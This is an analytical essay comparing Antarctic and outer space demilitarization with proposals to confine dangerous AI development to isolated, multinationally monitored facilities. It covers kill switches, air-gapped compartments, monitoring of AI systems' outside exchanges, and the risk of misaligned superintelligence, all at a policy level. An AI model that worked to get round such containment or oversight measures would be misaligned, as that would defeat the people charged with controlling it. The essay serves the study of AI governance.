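# Antarctic and outer space demilitarization as precedents for confining dangerous AI development to monitored, isolated facilities

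## The two treaties and the AI question they are asked to inform

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 are Cold War agreements that limit military activity in Antarctica and outer space. The United States and the Soviet Union joined both. Each treaty gives its members some right to inspect one another's installations, but neither created an international authority to enforce its rules. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence now ask whether rival states could make a similar agreement to confine the most dangerous AI work to a few isolated sites monitored by several governments.

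### Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. The signatories were the United States, the Soviet Union, Chile, Argentina, South Africa, Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France, Norway, Belgium and Japan (*The Antarctic Treaty*, 1959). All twelve had done research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of earth science, and in 1958 President Eisenhower invited them to Washington to settle the continent's future (Press and McGee, *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, 2026). Seven of the twelve claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty froze the claims without ruling on any of them. It came into force on 23 June 1961, once every signatory had ratified it.

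The Antarctic Treaty applies to everything south of 60 degrees south, including ice shelves, but does not affect states' rights on the high seas there. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM 48) (Results)* (2026), counted 58 parties as of April 2026. Twenty-nine are Consultative Parties, the states that do substantial research in Antarctica. Only they can make decisions, on which all 29 must agree, and only they can send inspectors.

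The original signatories hold that status permanently. Other states must earn it through scientific research and then persuade the existing members. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye all applied at the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, but Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported no consensus on any of them in its *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). An AI agreement on the same pattern would probably leave inspections to states with large AI industries, which are also the states most worth inspecting.

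### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967 and came into force on 10 October that year. It now has 118 parties. The U.S. Department of State's history and text of the agreement, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, describes it as the second "nonarmament" treaty, after the Antarctic Treaty, which served as a model for some of its provisions. A nonarmament treaty keeps weapons out of a place before anyone has based them there, which requires much less of a government than scrapping weapons it already owns.

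The two treaties differ mainly in how much they forbid. Demilitarization, a rule that keeps military bases, manoeuvres and weapons out of a place, is complete in Antarctica and partial in outer space. The Moon and other celestial bodies come under much the same rule as Antarctica. In orbit around the Earth, the treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (chiefly chemical and biological arms) but not other military uses, so spy satellites and satellites that relay orders to a fleet are lawful.

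The strict rule therefore covered places where no one had yet set foot in 1967, while the looser rule covered the region armed forces were already using. Anyone who cites the treaty as proof that rivals can demilitarize a contested place is relying on the easier part of it.

Governments have already tried once to extend the Antarctic model to another field, and the result is a caution for people who want to extend it again. In September 1960, Eisenhower asked the United Nations General Assembly to apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to outer space and celestial bodies. When the superpowers agreed on a text more than six years later, it applied the full ban only to celestial bodies. The space treaty also does not provide for a regular meeting of its members like the one at which the Antarctic Treaty's Consultative Parties can adopt new measures.

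### How states check on one another

Three arms control terms recur below. A declaration is a state's notice to the other parties of its sites, equipment, people and plans. Antarctic Treaty states, for example, must announce their expeditions and stations in advance, along with any soldiers or military equipment they mean to bring. An on-site inspection is a visit by inspectors from another state or an international body to check compliance. American inspectors visited stations belonging to Australia, China, India and Russia in January 2026. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to check on others without entering their sites.

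Each of these methods is weak alone, so they depend on one another. A declaration is reliable only if the government that writes it is honest, and inspectors can visit only the places they know about. Declarations leave out undeclared sites, where someone does restricted work without reporting it to the other parties, and inspectors will miss them too unless a satellite or an informant reveals them.

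Dual-use equipment, which can serve both civilian and military purposes or both permitted and forbidden ones, poses a different problem. A transport aircraft with an air force crew can fly scientists to an Antarctic station, which the treaty allows, but it could also fly in troops. An inspector who examines the aircraft learns very little about whether it will carry scientists or troops next.

### The AI work in question

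Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running text, images, computer code and practice tasks through an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights, while an automatic procedure keeps correcting the weights to improve the outputs. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. When the finished model runs, the weights stay fixed, and the chips use them to answer a question or carry out a task. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware used to train it.

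Compute is the computing power used in either activity, measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. It interests treaty designers because chips are physical. They are made in factories, fill buildings and draw a great deal of electricity, so an outsider has some hope of finding them. The weights are much harder to control than chips or an Antarctic military base, because they are a computer file that can be carried away on a storage drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and the original owner may not notice.

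AI chips are also extremely dual-use, since the same machines can train a permitted medical model one week and a forbidden one the next. Monitors therefore need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are. Checking what they are computing is called workload verification.

Most of the alarm concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI beyond the present frontier that would far exceed people at nearly all mental work. No developer has announced such a system, and writers sometimes use the term loosely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft agreement, gives "artificial general intelligence", "human-level machine intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence" as alternative names for systems that outperform human reasoning. That definition may be adequate for a warning, but it is too loose for a prohibition, because inspectors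 would have to know whether they were looking for a model about as good as a competent professional or one far better than every professional alive.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. It lists the usual dangers, including human extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended), instability between states, and deliberate misuse. It proposes an international halt to dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can go ahead without those risks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban, arguing that no country gains from building something that could wipe out humanity. Miotti founded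 and runs ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for such a ban.

Confinement is a middle course between banning dangerous AI development and leaving it unrestricted. The argument for it is that some dangerous work may be worth doing, if only because researchers may need to study powerful systems to make them safe, and that governments might accept a limit more readily if the work could continue somewhere. An isolated AI facility here means a site, monitored by several states and disconnected from outside networks, where researchers do AI work that the rules forbid elsewhere.

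No monitored, isolated facility for dangerous AI development exists. Companies and governments run heavily guarded data centres, but they guard them themselves and for their own purposes. Any comparison with Antarctica or outer space therefore sets an untested design against two agreements that have operated for decades.

The Antarctic Treaty bans military activity in one region but not elsewhere, so its inspectors need to search only that region. Confinement would do the reverse, allowing dangerous AI development in a few buildings and banning it everywhere else. Inspectors would therefore have to search the rest of the world, which is far larger than Antarctica and full of legitimate computers. Inside the facilities, monitors would have to watch dangerous work in progress and make sure that none of it gets out, a task that Antarctic inspectors mostly do not have.

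### Who has drawn the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys AI governance proposals that borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's civil aviation organisation, its climate science panel, the European physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements. It does not single out the Antarctic or the space treaty. One objection it records to the nuclear comparison is that the bombing of Hiroshima gave governments a common sense of danger in 1945, and nothing has yet done the same for AI. This objection has less force against the Antarctic and space treaties. The governments that negotiated them had seen what nuclear weapons do, but they acted before any disaster in Antarctica or in orbit had forced them to.

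Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, made an early comparison between AI and space in her August 2020 essay *Lessons from history*. Harding (2020) finds AI similar to space technology in the 1960s, when the potential advance was huge, nobody knew when or how it would come, people feared what could go wrong, and the great powers were posturing at each other. Governments still agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in a period Harding judges at least as unsafe as 2020, so she thinks people in AI who consider global agreement impossible are too gloomy. She also admires the treaty for being short. Its drafters settled what they could, left the rest, and had a framework in place before anyone walked on the Moon.

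Harding's essay is a persuasive answer to fatalism, but it does not try to make the case for an isolated AI facility. It is about international cooperation in general and does not discuss inspections or confining dangerous work. It is also a little unfair to the Outer Space Treaty in saying that the text does not account for private companies such as SpaceX, whose rise its drafters failed to foresee. They may well have failed to foresee it, but Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private bodies do in space and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise them. Since companies build most frontier AI, that clause could be among the more useful parts of the treaty to copy.

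The news site Quartz discussed Harding's idea and included two reservations from Zia Khan, who led work on technology and innovation at the Rockefeller Foundation. One is that algorithms are already everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s. This is a strong objection to a treaty covering all AI, but a weaker one to a treaty limited to superintelligence, which nobody has yet deployed. It still has some force there because the chips and skills that might produce superintelligence are already in commercial use.

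Khan also argues that fixed rules go out of date and need a body that can adjust them. The Antarctic Treaty has such a body, but it works by consensus. At its Hiroshima meeting, an overwhelming majority of the parties wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, yet the meeting settled for milder steps. If one or two governments can hold up a measure with that much support, it is hard to be confident that such a body could keep pace with AI.

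*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft AI treaty, uses historical analogies to answer the complaint that regulating AI development is a crazy idea, since states have done comparable things before. The speaker does not take the analogies to show that it will be easy, and grants that earlier agreements had flaws.

The two treaties are more informative when examined part by part, because a treaty can have an excellent ban and weak inspections, and an AI agreement could copy one without the other. The parts that matter for AI are the ban itself, the right to inspect, the share of sites that inspectors actually reach, the handling of dual-use equipment, remote detection, the response to a breach, and the means of containing dangerous material. For each part, it is fairly simple to establish what the treaty required and what happened. It is harder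 to determine whether the conditions that made it work, where it did work, also hold for AI.

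## Proposals for isolated, jointly monitored AI facilities

### From an island to a consortium

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the *Financial Times*. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and acts without supervision. In his thought experiment, "The Island", experts trying to build such AI would work in a highly secure enclosure with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and the experts could sell what they made only once it was provably safe.

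Hogarth took the idea of two separate regimes from biology. Governments regulate gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, far more strictly than new drugs, and have at times halted it after laboratory accidents. For the institution itself, he looked to CERN, an intergovernmental physics laboratory that does research without a profit motive. CERN is a good example of joint ownership but little help with the rest of the plan. It publishes its results, and building a rival collider is legal, though prohibitively expensive. The island would have to keep its work secret, and that work would have to be banned everywhere else. Hogarth does not say which states would belong, where the island would be, or who would monitor the people on it.

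Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) supplied many of the missing details. The paper describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop AI above a set level of training compute. The United States and China might champion it with a first group of supporting countries, and every other state could join. The site would be somewhere neutral and secure, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both powers.

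Scientists at MAGIC would work in separate compartments, on computers with no link to the internet. They would have to pass background checks, undergo continuing "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison for disclosing secrets. A non-compete clause would keep them out of similar projects after they left. They would start with systems about as capable as the largest of the day (GPT-4, in 2023) and try to build versions that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable systems; otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first useful products to be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program. MAGIC would check these tools for safety and then share them among its members.

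Everyone else would face a moratorium on large training runs. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any job above the limit, and member states would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new monitoring inside a country, because cloud companies already track what their customers use. Those records may be enough to monitor a start-up that rents chips, but they would probably not cover a secret government programme, since a government can build its own data centre and would be unlikely to rent one for that purpose.

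Andrea Miotti added an emergency system in *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the governments preparing for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Officials would watch for signs of danger and, if they saw any, use a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model from use. They would also hold drills, partly to measure how long a halt took.

In 2023 Miotti, one of the designers of the best-developed early version of confinement, wanted a joint laboratory that could go on to build powerful systems once it had evidence of safety. By June 2026 he was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, because he saw no technical method in sight that would let people control AI vastly more capable than themselves. Under the plan in his 2026 magazine article, which includes no laboratory, states would prevent superintelligence from being built at home and use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence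 against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. Miotti may still favour a joint laboratory at some later stage, since a magazine article leaves things out.

### Pooling the chips

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would confine more than MAGIC, which was to control the training of large models. The IOCCR would also control most of the chips that run finished models, because a growing share of AI capability comes from running many copies of a model or letting each copy work for longer. Running models is also easier to spread across data centres than training them, and so harder to monitor.

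The organisation would begin with the largest existing training centres and gradually merge them into one or a few sites. There it would develop safe advanced AI and use it to strengthen defences against dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered disease. It could use its best models for little else. Monitors would watch every exchange between the AI systems and the outside world, and the members would share the resulting technology. Research above a compute threshold would be illegal everywhere else. The threshold would fall as developers learned to get the same ability from fewer chips, so the ban would cover more of the world's computers over time.

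Unusually, members would keep some powers for themselves. The IOCCR could cut off a state that broke the rules, but a large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could also switch off computers remotely without the organisation's consent. A minority could also vote to pause AI progress. As a last resort, a single state could launch a military strike, which is one reason for putting the facilities far from cities.

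The proposal models the IOCCR's constitution on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the heavy industry of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common High Authority in the early 1950s. The IOCCR would have a similarly strong executive, which a parliament could dismiss. As the situation stabilised, states would get back more of the compute, under quotas that took account of population and need.

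The first members could be a few European countries, even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Canada, Japan and South Korea might follow, and ideally the United States and China would too. Such a group could do useful research and use its combined position in the chip supply chain to bargain. Until the United States and China joined, though, most frontier AI development would remain outside the group, and the IOCCR would have few dangerous projects to monitor except its own.

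### Halting the work, or sharing it

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) provides no site where prohibited work could continue. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement's fifteen articles, signatories may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Training runs above a fixed size would be illegal everywhere. Smaller but still substantial runs would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and monitors could pause them.

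MIRI's draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to move into a monitored facility. This threshold is low, since a cluster of that size cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025 and a well-funded university laboratory might own one. The chips would keep doing permitted work in the facility, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, while inspectors checked that they were doing nothing else. The plan therefore differs from confining dangerous development to such facilities, though the two are easy to confuse. The draft also restricts research into more efficient chips and training methods, because such progress would let people build dangerous systems with less hardware.

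An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A Coalition Technical Body under it would track chips, inspect facilities and update the definitions. Two members can agree faster than Antarctica's Consultative Parties, but the unanimity rule gives each a veto. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, would also need the Council's approval. Either country could therefore apparently block inspections of its own territory, where the other would most want them.

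Other groups would slow the work without banning it permanently. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research foundation, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, and they want the world to be ready when it comes.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) instead considers how governments should divide control if they were to build AGI together. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company created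 under American law, managed the system and hired other companies to build the equipment.

Voting shares depended on use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent beyond the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share required dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

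Intelsat worked well for its purpose. It covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and in 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent. It has large gaps as a guide to confinement, and Forethought does not offer it as one. Intelsat allowed free access to technical information, which a quarantine must prevent. The armed forces ran separate satellite systems. The Soviet Union, the main rival, was also outside, since Washington wanted Intelsat partly as a propaganda victory over it, and launched its own network in 1971. Intelsat is evidence that a leading power will share a valuable technology with its friends, but the Antarctic and space treaties are more relevant to whether enemies can restrain each other.

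Forethought does not claim that a joint AGI project is a good idea, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

| Design | Who owns the facilities | Who watches | Who may stop the work | What the rules ban outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's island | An intergovernmental body like CERN | Left open | Left open | All other attempts to build "God-like" AI |
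| MAGIC | The consortium, on behalf of member states | MAGIC inside; cloud companies and member states outside | MAGIC and, in an emergency, national or international regulators | Training above a compute limit |
| IOCCR | The organisation controls most frontier compute; states recover some later | The organisation and every member state | The organisation, or a large minority of members | Research above a falling compute threshold |
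| MIRI agreement | Existing owners, inside monitored facilities | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | The technical body, or either power's inspectors by refusing approval | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research, with no exempt site for building superintelligence |
| Intelsat model | Member states, in proportion to use | The members' governing committee | The United States; its allies jointly, on important decisions | Nothing for non-members; separate regional systems for members, at first |

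### Three arrangements that people confuse

People who call for "an international AI facility" may mean a joint laboratory, a set of national sites that rivals can inspect, or a ban backed by monitored chips. These proposals carry quite different risks.

In a joint laboratory, such as Hogarth's island or MAGIC, scientists from several countries work under one management. Each government learns about the work from its own people there, so there is less need for visiting inspectors. But the laboratory has to be in some country, and that country, or anyone able to overrun it, might seize the chips and model weights. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as the host with this kind of risk in mind.

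In Antarctica, countries run their own stations and open them to inspection by rivals. The IOCCR would start with a similar arrangement, because it would supervise existing data centres before merging them. The danger is greater for AI because a government that expelled the inspectors would keep the chips, the staff and the most advanced model anyone had been allowed to build, rather than a research station, and could continue development from there.

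Under the ban with monitored chips that MIRI proposes, the advanced model would not exist, so nobody could steal or seize it. A government that broke the agreement would still have to train one, which would give the others time to respond. But researchers would lose the chance to study the systems they are trying to make safe. MIRI's proposal makes only small exceptions, for some specialised safety training runs and secure testing of new models.

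The Antarctic record therefore applies most directly to national sites open to rivals, and none of the five designs relies on that arrangement alone. It gives less support to a single world laboratory, because rival countries have kept their own stations in Antarctica since before the treaty.

### The main objections

A body with a monopoly on the most capable AI might become the most powerful organisation in the world, which would give governments and factions a strong reason to try to capture it. This problem did not arise under the Antarctic and space treaties, because neither created an institution that owned much worth capturing.

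Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a handful of companies already hold this power and exercise it out of public view, and that open membership would at least give other countries a say and a share of the benefits. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about fairness, but it addresses capture less well, since they also want only a narrow group to take part in the most sensitive research. A small state could belong to MAGIC for years without knowing much about its work.

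The case for the IOCCR addresses the objection more directly. Its premise is that AI will concentrate power anyway, as companies with the most compute overtake the rest and governments hand more decisions to machines to keep up. The choice would then be between concentrated power with checks and concentrated power without them. The IOCCR's checks are limits on how it may use its own AI, a parliament that can dismiss its leaders, and off-switches held by its members.

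I would put most weight on the off-switches, if they could be made to work. 

These checks sit outside the organisation, so a captured leadership could not simply vote them away. But members would need continuing proof that the shutdown switches still worked, even though the organisation would have better AI than they did. A 30 percent minority could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated concession. Only states with suitable missiles could use a military strike as a check.

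MIRI's plan does not create a laboratory that someone could take over, but it does give two governments a veto over much of the world's AI. MIRI concedes that the agreement opens some routes to authoritarian rule, but judges the risk smaller than on the present course. Intelsat is a slightly encouraging precedent, because the United States accepted from the start that it would later renegotiate terms that favoured it. But a government would find it much harder to give up votes over a technology that could decide a war than over a telephone network.

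Putting everything in one place also gives thieves and attackers a single target. Hausenloy and colleagues respond by citing the security measures inside MAGIC and the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and whose nature the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946. The example is a poor one because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Supporters of the IOCCR argue that a few sites are easier to guard than many. Fewer sites do reduce the chances of a leak, but a leak from any one of them would give away the best model in the world.

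Hausenloy and colleagues grant that centralising safety research could make it less efficient, and that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. To address this, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would sacrifice some security and control. Since they count only a handful of companies at the frontier, such a network might not reduce the variety there by much. Researchers outside those companies would lose more. Under MIRI's limit, a university group with a good cluster would have to move it into a monitored facility, and could not pursue some lines of research at all.

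The replies are thinnest on political feasibility. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoria, but otherwise set the question aside. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could produce it. Hogarth expected that a catastrophe would be needed. These views may be correct, and they are a reason to have a draft ready, but they give little indication of how likely governments are to adopt it.

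Miotti points out that people were just as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. Deterrence as well as treaties contributed to that record, and several more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then. His better evidence is the breadth of support for a prohibition. In 2025 its supporters included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, who agree on little else.

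Supporters of the IOCCR cite the Coal and Steel Community as evidence that it could be set up quickly, since that body went from a French announcement in May 1950 to working institutions in the summer of 1952. They also suggest that European states could give advance, deliberately vague warnings that they would respond to unrestrained AI development with escalating measures. The proposal acknowledges real doubt about whether such pressure would do more good than harm. That doubt seems warranted, since threats from France or Britain might persuade Washington that it needed to move faster.

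### Where governments stand

No government has proposed a joint facility of this kind, and the United States has opposed the kind of authority that would run one. When Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Deccan Herald noted that the United States had already rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control.

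The G20 has since moved towards the American position. Its members adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes a shared preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. China and Russia backed the compact, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). In the same week, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology. American proposals to confine AI development are likely to face the same accusation.

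At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said the two sides would use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which does not help with drafting a ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

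The incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, in which senior officials open secure lines of communication and warn each other of major training runs. Verifiable limits come only after this step. Berkowitz found it unclear what would count as an incident or what each government would tell the other.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham is particularly worried about AI that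 improves itself with little or no human involvement.

His evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the successor to a government taskforce that Hogarth chaired in 2023. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even so, the four guardrails include no isolated site, no moratorium and no right for one state to inspect another. The closest measure to these is the independent checks, which apply to developers rather than governments.

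Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic law. It will therefore have no model of its own to show other countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China. Both countries had backed the Chapel Hill compact, which favours using existing regulators, only three months before Burnham spoke.

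## What the treaties forbid and why rivals agreed

American distaste for new international regulators predates AI. Muntean (2025), a former State Department official, recounts in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* that in 1959 Eisenhower's government wanted to keep the United Nations out of Antarctica because it expected "political maneuvering" there. The United States and the Soviet Union still accepted binding limits. How much each gave up depends on the wording of four articles and on what it got in return.

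### Soldiers but no bases

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as building bases and fortifications, holding manoeuvres or testing any type of weapon. The list is open-ended. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written for the think tank CSIS, Muntean points out that military measures are themselves only one example of a use that is not peaceful. A government therefore cannot prove that a new building complies just by showing that it is not a base. However, the drafters never defined "peaceful", and governments still argue about particular equipment.

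The same article lets states use soldiers and military equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose. Without that exception, several signatories would have struggled to reach their own stations. The US Navy, for example, had run Operation Highjump, the largest Antarctic expedition ever.

Article V of the Antarctic Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. The ban includes "peaceful" explosions, which mattered because scientists were then proposing to dig harbours and canals with nuclear charges. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto 2019) credits Argentina's delegation with doing more than any other to get these explosions banned too. Reactors that power a station or a ship remain legal. The text registered with the United Nations also provides that if every Consultative Party joins a wider agreement on nuclear energy, that agreement's rules apply in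 Antarctica. An AI treaty could adopt stricter technical standards in the same way, without a new negotiation.

### The frozen claims

The Antarctic agreement depended on a truce over who owned the land. By the 1950s Argentina, Chile and Britain all claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, the part nearest South America, and Eisenhower worried that they might fight over it. The United States recognised none of the seven national claims. Since 1924 it had held that discovery gave no title without settlement, and nobody could really settle Antarctica. It nevertheless spent two decades quietly building up grounds for its own claim.

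In 1948 the Truman administration sought a multilateral arrangement for Antarctica, but every claimant except Britain and New Zealand rejected the idea. In 1958 all seven claimants agreed to negotiate. Muntean credits two changes for the shift. Scientists from rival countries had worked together in Antarctica for 18 months during the International Geophysical Year, which gave governments a working example of cooperation. The United States had also taken up an idea from the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero, under which claimants would keep their claims but stop enforcing them.

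Article IV puts that idea into law. A state that joins the treaty does not give up its claim, or its grounds for a future claim, and does not recognise anyone else's. Nothing it does while the treaty is in force, including building more stations, can strengthen or weaken its legal position. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one during that time.

The freeze created a new worry for the claimants. If Australia could not enforce its claim, it could not stop another country from putting missiles on land it regarded as Australian. CSIS traces the claimants' insistence on Articles I and V to this fear of being attacked from territory they claimed. The military ban was therefore partly a condition of their agreeing to the freeze.

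### What the superpowers wanted from Antarctica

The United States led the negotiations partly because it feared that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had misgivings about inviting the Soviets, but the State Department replied that they were "already there" and would not leave if they were left out. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in a place where it had little to hide, and in exchange it kept its stations and its grounds for a claim and gained an equal say in running the continent.

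Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator of the Antarctic Treaty, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that inspections in Antarctica would give practical experience for later treaties on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament. The Soviet Union was then refusing such agreements, which would have brought inspectors onto its soil.

Phleger's testimony makes the precedent look more central than it was. Musto found that the Eisenhower administration at first liked the treaty because it seemed unlikely to affect wider disarmament talks. As the leading nuclear power, the United States did not want to commit in Antarctica to rules it might oppose elsewhere. Phleger accepted the idea of a precedent later, and he was speaking to senators whose votes he needed. The Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21. Opponents complained that nobody could trust the Soviets and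 that the United States should have claimed land in Antarctica.

### Orbit and the Moon

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Like the Antarctic Treaty, and in similar language, it forbids military bases, installations, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but allows military personnel to do peaceful work. The "peaceful purposes" clause does not cover orbit, where states promise only not to station weapons of mass destruction.

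That promise has several gaps. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction" or stop a state from firing a nuclear missile through space at a target, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains. States may also test lasers and other non-nuclear weapons in orbit, because the ban on testing covers only celestial bodies.

American officials were divided over what counted as placing a weapon in orbit under the Outer Space Treaty. On 25 January 1967, two days before the signing, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful launch of a missile designed to travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit before dropping its warhead. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that such a missile did not breach the treaty because it never completed an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed, according to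 *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a chapter of Stephen Buono's history *The Province of All Mankind*.

The two governments took years to agree even to this. Between 1960 and 1962 the Soviet Union refused to reserve space for peaceful uses unless the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept short- and medium-range missiles. It dropped that condition in 1963, after the two countries and Britain had agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The U.S. Department of State records that the American draft of June 1966 covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The Americans soon accepted the wider version. Buono writes that they did so because it did not interfere with their plans.

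The hardest arguments were about access. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a satellite-tracking station for one member to offer the same to all the others. The United States wanted inspectors to have free access to bases on the Moon. The Soviets eventually dropped their demand, which concerned places on Earth that both sides were already using. The Americans agreed that visits to Moon bases would require advance notice and reciprocity.

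Senators then asked what the armed forces would lose. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told them that military work in space would continue under the treaty and probably double. The United States would need more spy satellites to check on the Soviets, and more research on anti-satellite weapons to counter the non-nuclear ones that the treaty still allowed. The treaty therefore required little of the military. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to none.

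The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move* argues that the great powers left the text loose on purpose, to protect uses they could not yet foresee. It infers this mostly from their interests. The negotiating record is stronger evidence, at least that the omissions were deliberate. India called it "disastrous" that the American draft did not cover conventional weapons, and Mongolia warned that the exceptions for military equipment would let weapons in later, but the superpowers kept both gaps.

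Haste and honest ignorance probably contributed as well. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War. There was also a respectable legal case for waiting. Months before the first satellite flew, the US Navy's chief lawyer compared writing space law to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. People who object to defining superintelligence before anyone has built it make a similar argument.

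### How far the Antarctic model spread

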